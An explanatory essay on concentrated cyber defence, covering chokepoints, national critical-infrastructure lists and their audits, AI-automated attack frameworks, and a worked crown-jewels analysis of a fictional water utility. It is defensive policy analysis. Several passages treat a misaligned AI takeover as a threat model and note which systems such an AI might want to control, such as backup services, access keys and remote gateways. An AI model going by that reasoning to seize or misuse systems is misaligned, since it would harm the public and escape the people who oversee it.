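# Defending chokepoints and critical functions instead of every system

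## Why defenders choose a few systems to protect first

Concentrated defence means protecting a few chosen systems better than the rest, because the defender cannot protect everything equally well. Governments do this by keeping national lists of critical infrastructure, the systems and assets whose loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public health. Single organisations do it by identifying their "crown jewels", the few systems or data without which their mission would fail.

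Defenders choose a few systems to protect first because they have to guard an organisation's whole attack surface, while an attacker needs only one route to its goal. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to enter or influence the organisation's systems, including web servers, staff mailboxes, suppliers' connections and old test machines left running by mistake. A route is a sequence of steps by which the attacker could reach its goal. At a waterworks, a route might begin with a clerk's stolen password, continue through a shared file server and end at the computer that sets the chlorine dose.

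A chokepoint is a system, resource or institution that every route to a given goal must pass through. Suppose only one computer at a waterworks can change the dose of treatment chemicals. A defender who keeps control of that computer can keep the water safe to drink even after losing the mailbox and the file server. The same computer is not a chokepoint for a thief who wants customers' bank details, so defenders have to specify a goal before they can identify its chokepoints.

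In 1998 President Clinton directed federal agencies to "swiftly eliminate any significant vulnerability" in critical infrastructure, but the systems were so large that agencies had to manage the risk instead. Some defenders set priorities by critical function rather than by machine. A critical function is a service society needs, such as supplying water, whichever assets provide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a shift in American policy from guarding particular assets toward keeping functions running. The shift is meant to make any single asset matter less. Federal programmes now use both approaches.

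Most of this thinking was developed for human attackers and natural disasters. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, is a different kind of opponent. The worst outcome would be a takeover, in which one AI, or several acting together, gains power that people can no longer take back. If every route to a takeover ran through a few systems or institutions, people could prevent one by guarding those few, even if other systems were compromised. Whether such chokepoints exist depends on what a takeover would require, and the existence of national lists doesn't show that they do.

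### The arithmetic of covering everything

Suppose a defender has 10,000 systems, each with a 0.999 probability of going a year without a breach. Suppose also that breaches are independent and that any one of them gives the attacker what it wants. The probability that no system is breached that year is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, and the defender should expect around ten breaches. To raise the probability of a year without breaches to 0.98, the defender would have to cut each system's annual probability of a breach from one in a thousand to about two in a million.

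Now suppose the defender wants to deny attackers 20 particular goals, and each goal has one chokepoint. If each chokepoint again holds with probability 0.999, all 20 hold with probability 0.98. Each system is only as secure as before, so the improvement comes entirely from having fewer places where a failure matters.

However, a single overlooked route can undo much of that gain. Suppose the defender has missed a route to one of the 20 goals that bypasses its chokepoint, and the defenses on that route stop the attacker only half the time. The probability that the attacker reaches none of the goals falls from 0.98 to 0.49. Perfecting all 20 chokepoints would raise it only to 0.50, so further spending on them would help very little until someone finds the missed route.

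Real failures are seldom independent. If all 20 chokepoints run the same software, one flaw can open them together. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the probability that all hold rises from 0.98 to 0.999, but the defender loses all 20 at once when they fail. Shared flaws also undermine layered protection. Two barriers that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million if they are independent, but one time in a thousand if they share the same flaw. The example is also too pessimistic for the defender in one respect, because a foothold on an unimportant machine is often only the first step in an attack. These figures illustrate why a short list appeals and how it can fail, but they do not estimate anyone's real risk.

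### How much defenders manage to fix

Each publicly reported software flaw receives an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecasts the number of new entries each year. In February 2026, its median forecast for the year was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*). By June, it had raised the forecast to about 66,000, or some 180 a day (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes nearly all of the overshoot to two organisations that greatly expanded their reporting. The count is therefore a better measure of defenders' workload than of software quality, because defenders have to sort through the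 entries whatever the reason for their number.

Defenders already have a much shorter list to work from. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it held 1,526 entries in February 2026. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in that catalogue, and used a separate set of over a billion detection records to track how long such flaws stayed open. On every measure below, 2025 was worse than 2024.

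| Flaws in CISA's catalogue, as measured by Verizon | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fixed everywhere they occurred | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number facing one organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share still open 28 days after detection | 27% | 35% |

Defenders fixed more flaws than before but still fell behind, and negligence explains little of this. Detection records in the dataset grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations barely changed. Throughout the four years, 60% to 70% of these flaws remained open a week after detection, however mature the organisation. Verizon tentatively suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organisations can do it. Alex Pinto, the lead author, was blunter in a presentation covered by IT Brew's *By the numbers*,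 saying, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." The pattern reflects current staffing and tools, and automated patching might break it. For now, defenders are in effect choosing which flaws to leave open, even if they don't do so deliberately.

Attackers benefit from the backlog. Exploited flaws were the entry point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. The data ends in October 2025, before the attack tools of 2026 came into wide use.

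### What AI attack tools change

On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI that use large language models to automate stages of an intrusion. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes the agency as saying that these frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, and with them "both the number of organizations targeted and the variety of attack paths pursued", but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many or name the victims.

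Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports November findings from Google's threat analysts, who also found attackers using familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched systems, at greater speed and scale. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic examined the records of 793 users whom Anthropic had sanctioned for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Under 2.5% of the techniques these users pursued with AI help were rare, meaning that at most one known piece of existing software performs them. These findings all describe people using AI tools, and they may soon be out of date because Google's analysts expect fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

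Attackers' speed alone undermines a defence that relies on reacting. The FBI described intrusions that went from initial targeting to privileged access "in under three hours", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Verizon's 43 days run from the detection of a flaw and the FBI's three hours from the choice of a target, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a defender who waits for an intruder to appear before patching will be far too late.

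For concentrated defence, the variety of attack paths matters more than the speed of attacks. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled human attackers used to be scarce, so they focused on valuable targets and everyone else faced only routine automated scanning. AI agents are cheap enough to search a company's old interfaces, forgotten subdomains and archived web pages, so obscurity no longer protects anyone. In the worked example, the overlooked route held half the time, perhaps only because few people looked for it. If automated searching cuts that to one time in ten, the defender's overall chance of holding drops from 0.49 to about 0.10, even though all 20 chokepoints are as strong as before.

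Early reports from victims fit Roth's argument. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gathered more than 800 security chiefs and specialists four days after the FBI's warning. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* reports that attackers had come in through forgotten and acquired systems, exposed sign-up and password-reset pages, keys leaked in public code and flaws in third parties' products. Yet the alliance's first instruction was to lock down the entry points of the three most critical applications within the week. Fastly sells protection for web applications, so its summary deserves some caution. But the instruction is consistent with the reports, because a defender with one week can do the most good near the systems whose loss would be most damaging, even though attackers enter through neglected ones.

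### Three conditions for a short list to work

Concentrated defence stops an attacker only if all of these hold:

1. Every route to the attacker's goal passes a small set of points.
2. The defender can identify those points.
3. The defender can hold them.

People often use the word "chokepoint" for something weaker than the first condition requires. Verizon calls the abuse of stolen credentials a "mitigation target chokepoint", with some reason, because it was the opening step in only 13% of the breaches studied but appeared at some stage in 39%. Protecting credentials is therefore very worthwhile. But most of the breaches showed no credential abuse at any stage, so a defence that stopped all of it would have left those routes open. Blocking a large share of attacks is a success against ordinary crime, but one open route may be enough for a takeover, which people could not reverse.

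Identifying the right points has been hard for attackers as well as defenders. In the Second World War, Allied planners searched for industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy. The Congressional Research Service recounts that they persistently struggled to find truly critical nodes, and that the economy often absorbed even successful strikes. It could do so because it had other ways to produce what it needed. Similarly, an attacker with many alternative routes can go around each point the defender blocks, and the defender may learn that a point was not critical only after spending money to block it.

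Protecting a chokepoint requires authority over it, which the defender may lack. Private companies own much of America's critical infrastructure, so the federal government often depends on their willingness to invest. Companies in turn depend on their suppliers, and may know which supplier's server is the chokepoint but have no power to fix it. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% the year before. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in one of its datasets had fully corrected missing or badly configured multifactor authentication (a login check beyond the password) on their cloud accounts.

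### Disruption and control

Defenders cannot check any of the three conditions until they have specified what the attacker wants. People often confuse two different aims, disruption (making a system fail) and control (using it).

An accident can disrupt a critical function. According to MeriTalk, US transport secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate hearing on 2 December 2026 that an improperly configured router had caused a nationwide halt to airline departures. That router belongs near the top of any list that ranks systems by the harm their failure would do. But the failure is not evidence of what an attacker could have gained by operating the router.

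Other systems matter far more when an attacker controls them than when they break. If a backup service goes down for a day, most customers will hardly notice unless they need to restore something. Yet according to The Vanguard USA, the FBI cited an attack in which intruders compromised customers of one such service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and through them reached over 2,250 tenants, the separate customer accounts further along the supply chain. Amazon's threat researchers described a clearer example, in which attackers damaged nothing but stole keys to commercial AI models and used them to power a search for more keys. The loss of one such key would count for little on a list of critical assets.

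The statutory definition of critical infrastructure in American law, which dates from 2001, covers systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. A 2003 presidential directive also told agencies to guard against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials had therefore considered attackers who use a system, but the test for what counts as critical still depends on the consequences of losing it. An AI seeking power might want the electricity to stay on and the data centres to keep running. A list based on the harm that failure would cause would include some of the systems it needed, since those that millions of people rely on are often worth controlling too, but it could leave out backup services and access keys.

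The remedies can even conflict. A second control room with full authority over the pumps keeps water flowing if the first one burns down, but it also gives an intruder a second place from which to run the pumps. Switching a system off ends an intruder's control of it but causes the disruption that the operator spends most of its effort trying to avoid, so operators hesitate. Roth writes in Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

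## Drawing up a national list of critical assets, functions and companies

A government that wants to protect its most important infrastructure must first decide whether to list assets, functions or organisations. For drinking water, these could be a treatment plant, the supply of water and the company that runs the plant. Emergency planners tend to need a list of assets, because they have to know which sites lie in a hurricane's path. A list of functions is more useful to analysts looking for other ways to keep water flowing, while a list of organisations identifies whom officials can warn, help or regulate. The United States has drawn up all three kinds of list since 2001, and federal auditors have documented much of what went wrong.

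### Assets: from 160 entries to 77,069

The 2001 statutory definition tests for "incapacity or destruction" but sets no numerical threshold, so officials had to work out which assets qualified. In February 2003 the White House told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was about to open, to develop a uniform method for identifying them and use it to build a comprehensive database. The department built the database without the uniform method, and from 2004 it asked states and territories for nominations. They sent in thousands. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Asset Database had 160 entries in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, including nuclear power plants, dams, petting zoos and water parks.

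The department's inspector general concluded in 2006 that many entries were "unusual, or out-of-place", and that the department could give no assurance that the truly critical assets were included. Counting entries also could not show which city had more to protect, because San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as a single asset, while New York listed subway stations one by one.

In 2007 Congress put the database into law and ordered DHS to keep a separate, classified list of the assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. CISA, which is part of DHS, now runs the scheme as the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program. States nominate assets each year and CISA decides which ones qualify. At first DHS went by capacity, such as how many people a building could hold or how much a pipeline could carry. After 2009 it judged nominations by four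 consequences of losing the asset:

- deaths
- economic loss
- the length of a mass evacuation
- damage to national security

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, explains that an asset enters Level 1 only if its loss would cross the thresholds for at least two of the four consequences. DHS compares losses on that scale to Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 11. The exact thresholds are not public. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, less than 2% of the number in the 2006 database, and only 88 were in Level 1.

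### Why few people used the shorter list

The shorter list left out minor assets such as petting zoos, but hardly anyone GAO interviewed was using it. None of the officials from four federal sector agencies used it regularly, and only one of six state homeland security agencies did. Nine of 12 regional CISA advisers questioned its relevance or usefulness. GAO acknowledged that the interviews were not a representative sample. However, senior CISA officials made similar complaints, which is stronger evidence because they had the least reason to criticise the programme. One said that it was not identifying any significant infrastructure beyond what CISA and its partners already knew about.

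The numbers support that official's account. Between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, states nominated 421 assets and the list grew by a net 38. CISA turned down most nominations, mainly for technical reasons. Some lacked documents on economic losses or evacuation times, and others lacked support for the claim that deaths would be "prompt". These strict requirements did much to keep the list from inflating, but they could also keep a dangerous site off it because its paperwork was incomplete.

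Since fiscal year 2017, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had submitted nominations or updates in any one year. Some states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed. A state might therefore have few recent entries because it has little critical infrastructure or because it stopped submitting them.

Federal grants, however, gave states a reason to list more assets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts listed assets when it calculates states' relative risk for preparedness grants, and the count makes up roughly 10% of the formula. CISA officials said that this encourages states to nominate borderline assets, and that their own reviewers had found facilities that were no longer operating. FEMA officials told GAO that the counts weren't strongly correlated with a state's risk score, and that they would prefer a different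 measure. The incentive was probably weak in dollar terms.

While preparing for a major hurricane in 2017, water officials found that the list could include a large hospital but leave out the water system it depended on. If the water failed, the hospital would have to evacuate. After that, the water sector generally disregarded the list.

The programme still had some value. When a hurricane approaches, CISA staff search the list for vulnerable sites in its path and pass the results to regional colleagues, who monitor those sites. A list of places suits this task because a storm strikes a known area over a few days. Officials said the programme had also taught them a good deal about what happens when particular assets fail.

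### Functions: 55 entries and 3,319 parts

In April 2019 CISA published a set of 55 National Critical Functions, drawn up with government and industry partners from all 16 official infrastructure sectors. CISA's *National Critical Functions* sorts them into four groups. Nine connect people and machines, for example through internet access. Nine distribute things such as electricity and cargo. Another 24 manage matters such as hazardous materials and national emergencies, and 13 supply goods and services such as clean water and housing.

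Nobody can directly protect a function such as "supply water", so CISA has to trace each function to things that people can protect. In this process, called functional decomposition, analysts split the function into sub-functions, find the systems that carry out each one, such as public water systems, and then identify the assets that support those systems, such as treatment plants. An asset qualifies because of what it contributes to the function. In principle, this should identify the water system that the hurricane planners found missing, because a hospital cannot provide medical care without it.

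Kolasky (2021), then head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, reported in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* that CISA had broken all 55 functions into 294 primary and 1,059 secondary sub-functions. It had gone further in many cases, for a total of 3,319 sub-functions, or about 60 per function. His staff were still checking the results with other agencies and companies. A few months later, GAO reported that CISA was still working down from systems to assets. Starting from functions had given CISA a better reason for including each item, but it had not yet produced a short list.

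CISA also did not rank the 55 functions. Two of its regional advisers told GAO that this made everything equally critical, and that they had no clear sense of what to protect first. Most of the 25 officials and industry representatives GAO asked were not involved with the framework, did not know about it or were unsure what it was for. Seven knew about it and supported it. CISA replied that it had built the framework for national analysis, and that people with local duties were the least likely to know about it.

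The framework was more useful for working out the effects of an event that had already happened. After a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, CISA used the functions to project what a long closure would do. Fuel would back up in storage on the Gulf Coast until refineries had to slow down or shut, while reserves on the East Coast drained and fuel trucks became scarce. Planners would have learned much less from the pipeline's entry on a list of assets.

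In 2022, GAO recommended that CISA write down the framework's goals and a strategy for reaching them. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July 2025. CISA officials said they were checking the framework against Executive Order 14239, a March 2025 order that moves responsibility for preparedness toward state and local governments.

### Organisations: size, connections and control

A national list of critical assets and functions needs to name the companies that run them, so that officials know whom to warn or serve with a legal notice. President Obama's Executive Order 13636 of 2013 required DHS to identify each year the infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The owners are called "Section 9 entities", after the relevant section of the order. That section also barred DHS from identifying commercial information technology products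 or consumer information technology services, which kept widely used software off the list even though a flaw in one product can expose thousands of users.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) extended the idea in April 2024. It told CISA to identify Systemically Important Entities, organisations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm across the country. The memorandum prescribed no method and left the details to federal agencies.

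In 2023, the research organisation RAND proposed identifying critical companies by their size and their interconnection with other companies. The two measures identify different firms. A bank with tens of millions of customers is important because of its size. Ranking companies only by revenue or staff would probably miss a small company whose software runs inside most hospitals, even though its failure could stop more surgery than the closure of any one hospital.

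Size is much easier to measure, however, and regulators have relied on it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report cyber incidents to the government. Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, a company in a critical sector would have to report if it exceeded a threshold for employees or revenue, or if it met criteria specific to its sector. Companies would determine for themselves whether they were covered. CISA justified the size threshold by arguing that attackers are more likely to target large companies and that the consequences are likely to be worse. The sector criteria are meant to cover some important smaller companies, including certain makers of drugs and medical devices.

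### What a place on a list brings

In the United States, designating something as critical usually gives the state less power over it than people often assume, and the effects vary from list to list.

| List | What goes on it | Legal basis | What a listing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised assets | Sites, clusters and systems | Statute (2007) | A small weight in state grants and attention during disasters |
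| National Critical Functions | 55 functions | CISA framework (2019) | No direct effect on any owner, but a guide for federal analysis |
| Section 9 entities | Infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic | Executive order (2013) | Confidential notice to the owner, with no new duties from the order itself |
| Systemically Important Entities | Organisations | Presidential memorandum (2024) | Priority for federal information and resources, and possibly risk management requirements |
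| Companies covered by incident reporting | Organisations above size or sector thresholds | Statute (2022) and proposed rule (2024) | A duty to report cyber incidents once the rule is final |

The legal basis affects how easily a list can change or disappear. CISA officials felt unable to make major changes to the prioritised asset list, despite its poor reputation, because a statute requires it and FEMA uses it. A president can revoke an executive order or a memorandum without Congress's approval. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the field in March 2026, the policy documents meant to carry out Executive Order 14239 had not appeared, so the future of the Systemically Important Entities was unsettled. CISA was still collecting comments on the incident reporting rule in February 2026.

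A designation can also have unintended effects. In March 2020 CISA issued advisory guidelines on critical infrastructure workers to help state and local officials decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. Some states wrote the guidelines into their own closure rules, which gave them legal force there. Labour groups and local authorities then disputed some companies' claims to be exempt. When being on a list brings benefits, companies have a reason to argue that they belong on it, just as states have a reason to list more assets when grants depend on the number listed.

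The US government has stronger powers over electricity. During a declared grid emergency, the energy secretary can order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take specified measures. The secretary can decide during the emergency what counts as critical, so the power does not depend on a list compiled years earlier.

### The European Union, Britain and Australia

Other governments place firmer duties on the organisations they list. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers 11 sectors and gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, has its infrastructure in the country, and an incident that stopped the service would cause significant disruption. In most of the sectors, it must then assess its own risks, take measures to withstand them and report serious incidents, normally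 within 24 hours. Most of these duties start ten months after the state notifies the organisation, so one identified at the deadline may have until about mid-2027 to comply.

The directive requires states to weigh factors such as the number of users, the dependence of other sectors and the company's market share, but it lets each state set its own thresholds. Neighbouring states could therefore treat similar companies differently. The United States had a similar problem with light rail and subway stations, but under the directive a company's legal duties also depend on how it is classified.

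Britain defines national infrastructure more broadly than the American statute does. Its definition includes people and processes as well as facilities, and it refers to "loss or compromise", which seems to cover a system that an intruder controls but has not broken. The Congressional Research Service notes that several foreign definitions include processes, services, organisations or supply chains. British regulations from 2018 use published thresholds to determine which companies have cyber duties. A drinking water supplier, for example, has these duties if it serves 200,000 people or more, and regulators may designate smaller suppliers if their failure would be serious enough. Publishing the thresholds lets companies check whether the duties apply to them, but attackers can read them too.

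Australia regulates a broad set of critical assets and keeps a confidential list of a smaller group within it. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 defines classes of asset across 11 sectors, and owners may have to register the assets, report incidents and run risk management programmes. The home affairs minister can privately declare some of these assets to be "systems of national significance", but must first consider, among other things, how other critical assets depend on them. The American asset list did not require this in 2022. Once an asset is declared, the government can require its owner to hold cyber exercises or assess vulnerabilities.

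### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All of these schemes need information from companies and local officials, and the American channels for sharing it weakened in 2025. That March, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies and agencies a legal framework for confidential talks. A replacement was under discussion in early 2026. At the same time as the council ended, Executive Order 14239 gave states more responsibility, although several had already told auditors they couldn't do the modelling the asset list required.

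MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk* reports that CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration. By September 2026, at least 250 prospective employees had tentative offers and were waiting for clearances or other final steps. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) quotes the acting director, Nick Andersen, as calling for "ruthless prioritization" in June. In September he said that the government could not protect every system equally. This is the usual argument for concentrated defence, but an agency that had lost so many staff would have to make it whether or not it had a good list.

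On 26 October 2026 CISA published its strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026), it supports President Trump's cyber strategy and the National Resilience Strategy of June 2026. The main change for national lists is that CISA will give less weight to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", which prepare infrastructure for any cause of failure, from storms to hacking. Federal policy had moved toward such approaches after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. CISA now plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would most damage public safety, the economy and national security, and to use more intelligence about adversaries.

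The agency will also help the White House develop a National Risk Register to identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. CISA was already compiling a register of risks to the 55 functions in 2021. If the estimates are reliable, quantifying the risks would address the advisers' complaint that nothing was ranked.

It is too early to judge the strategy by its results. CISA gave itself 60 days, until 25 December 2026, to begin reviewing its services. A plan for carrying out the strategy is due by late April 2027 and a progress report by late October. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) cites the news site Nextgov's observation that the strategy does not identify which services will lose resources. Operators therefore cannot tell which kinds of federal help they can still count on.

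Ranking assets by consequences may not fix much. DHS, and later CISA within it, had ranked them purely by consequences for more than a decade before GAO's audit, and officials still found the results of little use. Greater use of intelligence could help against known foreign hacking groups, whose past behaviour gives some clue to what they will attack next. It may help less against a misaligned AI, which might have no such record before it acted.

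### How many small losses escape the thresholds

The most serious weakness of the asset list was that it could leave out assets whose loss would cause serious harm only if many failed together. CISA officials gave GAO the example of a large transformer, which changes the voltage so that the grid can carry the electricity. Operators design the grid to cope with losing one, so a single transformer may fall below every threshold. If many transformers share a flaw, an attacker could disable them together and cause a regional or national blackout.

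Kolasky's paper gives an illustrative threshold of 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. Suppose 200 small utilities use the same control software, and an attacker exploits a flaw in it to cut off 60,000 customers at each utility for three days. None of the utilities belongs on the list if officials apply the threshold to each one separately. But if they apply it to the function of distributing electricity, the total is 12 million customers, or 120 times the threshold.

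Lowering the threshold to 50,000 customers would bring in all 200 utilities, but also every other utility of that size, including those with different software. The list would start to grow back toward the size of the 2006 database. If officials use one threshold, applied to each site individually, they have to choose between listing too many sites and leaving out critical ones, and I see no figure that avoids both problems.

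DHS found a partial remedy in 2008, after Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and caused a national shortage of certain petrochemicals. States may now nominate a cluster of sites that meet the thresholds only when counted together, provided a single event could disrupt the whole cluster. This condition suits a Gulf Coast hurricane much better than an attacker who works through hundreds of organisations over several months. In 2022 the criteria allowed for a single cyber incident but not for a prolonged or cascading one.

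CISA reviewed the thresholds after the audit and decided in March 2024 that they were appropriate. But its guidance for fiscal year 2025 includes cyber-driven events among the scenarios that states can use, so GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. This may not solve the transformer problem, because a nomination still has to meet the same thresholds.

A better remedy is to list the shared component. Kolasky describes two measures that support this approach. The first is how pervasive a dependence is, for example when many natural gas compressor stations use pumps from one manufacturer. The second is whether a harm is scalable, meaning that it could happen repeatedly because of a shared vulnerability. By these measures, the control software in the example would rank high and each of the 200 utilities could stay low. One supplier would then have to fix one product, although every utility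 would still have to install the fix.

The AI attack tools of 2026 make this more urgent, because an attacker who can strike 200 small utilities has less need to strike a large one.

### Tests that cover misuse as well as loss

The wording of each test also affects whether a list includes systems that an intruder would want to use rather than disrupt. NSM-22 refers to disruption or malfunction, so, like the 2001 statute, it does not clearly cover an intruder who quietly controls a system and keeps it working. The definition of a National Critical Function is somewhat wider because it adds "corruption", which could describe a function that still operates but no longer does what the public needs.

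The federal government's list of its own most important information systems goes furthest in covering misuse as well as failure. The Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to identify "High Value Assets", whose unauthorised "access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" could significantly harm the country. A system can qualify because of what an intruder could do with it, even if its failure would cause little trouble. The list covers only federal systems and data, so a private backup service or a commercial AI company's access keys would fall outside it. Each agency must also identify its own High Value Assets, so the national list is limited by how well agencies know their own systems.

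## Finding the most important systems inside one organisation

A national list may name a water company, but the company's staff still have to work out which of their machines to protect first. One established method is Crown Jewels Analysis. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has practised it since the late 2000s. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) defines a crown jewel as a device that can make the mission fail if it fails or does not perform as intended.

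Analysts look for an organisation's most important systems by working down from its mission. They list the mission's objectives, then the tasks and system functions each objective needs, then the assets that support each function. Staff rate how badly each item would suffer if something it depends on failed, and the analysts use those ratings to rank the assets.

### A small water utility, step by step

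A fictional utility treats river water at one plant and sends it to a town through 30 unstaffed pumping stations. Its managers set two objectives, to keep the water safe to drink and to keep it flowing. The ratings below are also fictional.

MITRE weights objectives with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which managers compare objectives two at a time and analysts turn the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. In a sample hospital analysis in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)* (Fitzpatrick, 2021), delivering healthcare has a weight of 0.348 and staying cost-effective has 0.174. The water utility needs only one comparison. If its managers judge safety to be 1.5 times as important as flow, the weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for flow.

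A full model has one layer for people's tasks, such as monitoring the network, and another for system functions, such as collecting readings from the pumps. To keep the example small, it merges them into four functions. Staff then rate what losing each function would do to each objective. Fitzpatrick's default values are:

- 95 if the objective becomes impossible
- 70 if the objective suffers even with a workaround
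- 30 if staff can still meet it with a documented workaround they have trained for
- 0 if there is no effect

| Function lost | Safe water (0.6) | Steady flow (0.4) | Weighted score | Weight of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing chemicals | 95 | 0 | 57 | 0.26 |
| Pumping | 70 | 95 | 80 | 0.36 |
| Monitoring | 70 | 30 | 54 | 0.24 |
| Restoring failed systems | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.14 |

Pumping gets 70 for safety because dirty groundwater can leak into pipes that lose pressure. Its weighted score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 95 = 80, and dividing that by the column's total of 221 gives a weight of 0.36.

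Staff then rate how much losing each asset would affect each function. The staff directory is the database that checks who may sign in to the utility's computers. The treatment controller is the computer that sets the chemical dose.

| Asset lost | Dosing (0.26) | Pumping (0.36) | Monitoring (0.24) | Restoring (0.14) | Score | Does an objective fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | 30 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 78 | Yes |
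| Control-room server | 30 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 65 | Yes |
| Water-quality sensors | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 35 | No |
| Pump controllers | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 34 | Yes |
| Remote access gateway | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 22 | No |
| Operator workstations | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 18 | No |
| Backup server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 13 | No |
| Treatment controller | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | No |

The last column comes from a separate step, in which MITRE's software simulates the failure of each asset in turn and traces the effects up to the functions and objectives that depend on it. If the directory fails, nobody can sign in to run the pumps, so pumping fails. Pumping is rated 95 for steady flow, so the town loses its water. If the backup server fails, staff cannot restore other systems, but that function is rated only 30 for both objectives, so neither objective fails. The crown jewels are therefore the directory, the control-room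 server and the pump controllers.

The treatment controller ranks last, below the backup server and the remote access gateway, even though it is the obvious machine to protect. The plant's operators have practised dosing by hand, so they can manage without it for a while. Every function uses the directory, but nobody has planned for a day without it. The directory is an example of the hidden, unexpected crown jewels that Fitzpatrick says the analysis can reveal.

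Fitzpatrick also warns that the weights reflect general importance and do not by themselves measure impact. The sensors outscore the pump controllers by a point, but only losing the pump controllers cuts off the town's water. Where lives are at stake, as in crewed spaceflight, analysts can set the software to treat every 70 as a failure. A water utility might reasonably do the same, which would add the sensors to its crown jewels.

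MITRE's process ends with what-if questions. Suppose the utility creates an emergency account that works without the directory and trains staff to use it. The directory's ratings for pumping, monitoring and restoring fall from 95 to 30, and its score falls from 78 to 30, so it is no longer a crown jewel. The cheapest improvement here is a workaround rather than a security product, although the emergency account also gives an intruder another way in.

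### Rating what an intruder could do

The ratings so far cover loss, where an asset stops working. Staff could also rate corruption, where an asset keeps running but produces wrong results. If a sensor stops reporting, operators will take samples by hand, but if it reports false readings, they may not realise that they need to. Staff could also rate misuse, where an intruder uses an asset that is working as designed. For example, someone who steals an engineer's password can use the remote access gateway just as the engineer would.

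MITRE's definition can include all of these, since it covers failure to perform as intended, and Kertzner and colleagues also write about assets that an attacker compromises. But analysts who simulate failures will mostly learn what happens when an asset is lost. The utility can rate its assets again by asking what an intruder who controlled each one could do to each function.

| Asset misused | Dosing | Pumping | Monitoring | Restoring | Misuse score | Loss score | Could an objective fail? |
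|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 78 | Yes |
| Remote access gateway | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 22 | Yes |
| Control-room server | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 82 | 65 | Yes |
| Operator workstations | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 82 | 18 | Yes |
| Backup server | 70 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 74 | 13 | No |
| Water-quality sensors | 70 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 41 | 35 | No |
| Pump controllers | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 34 | Yes |
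| Treatment controller | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 8 | Yes |

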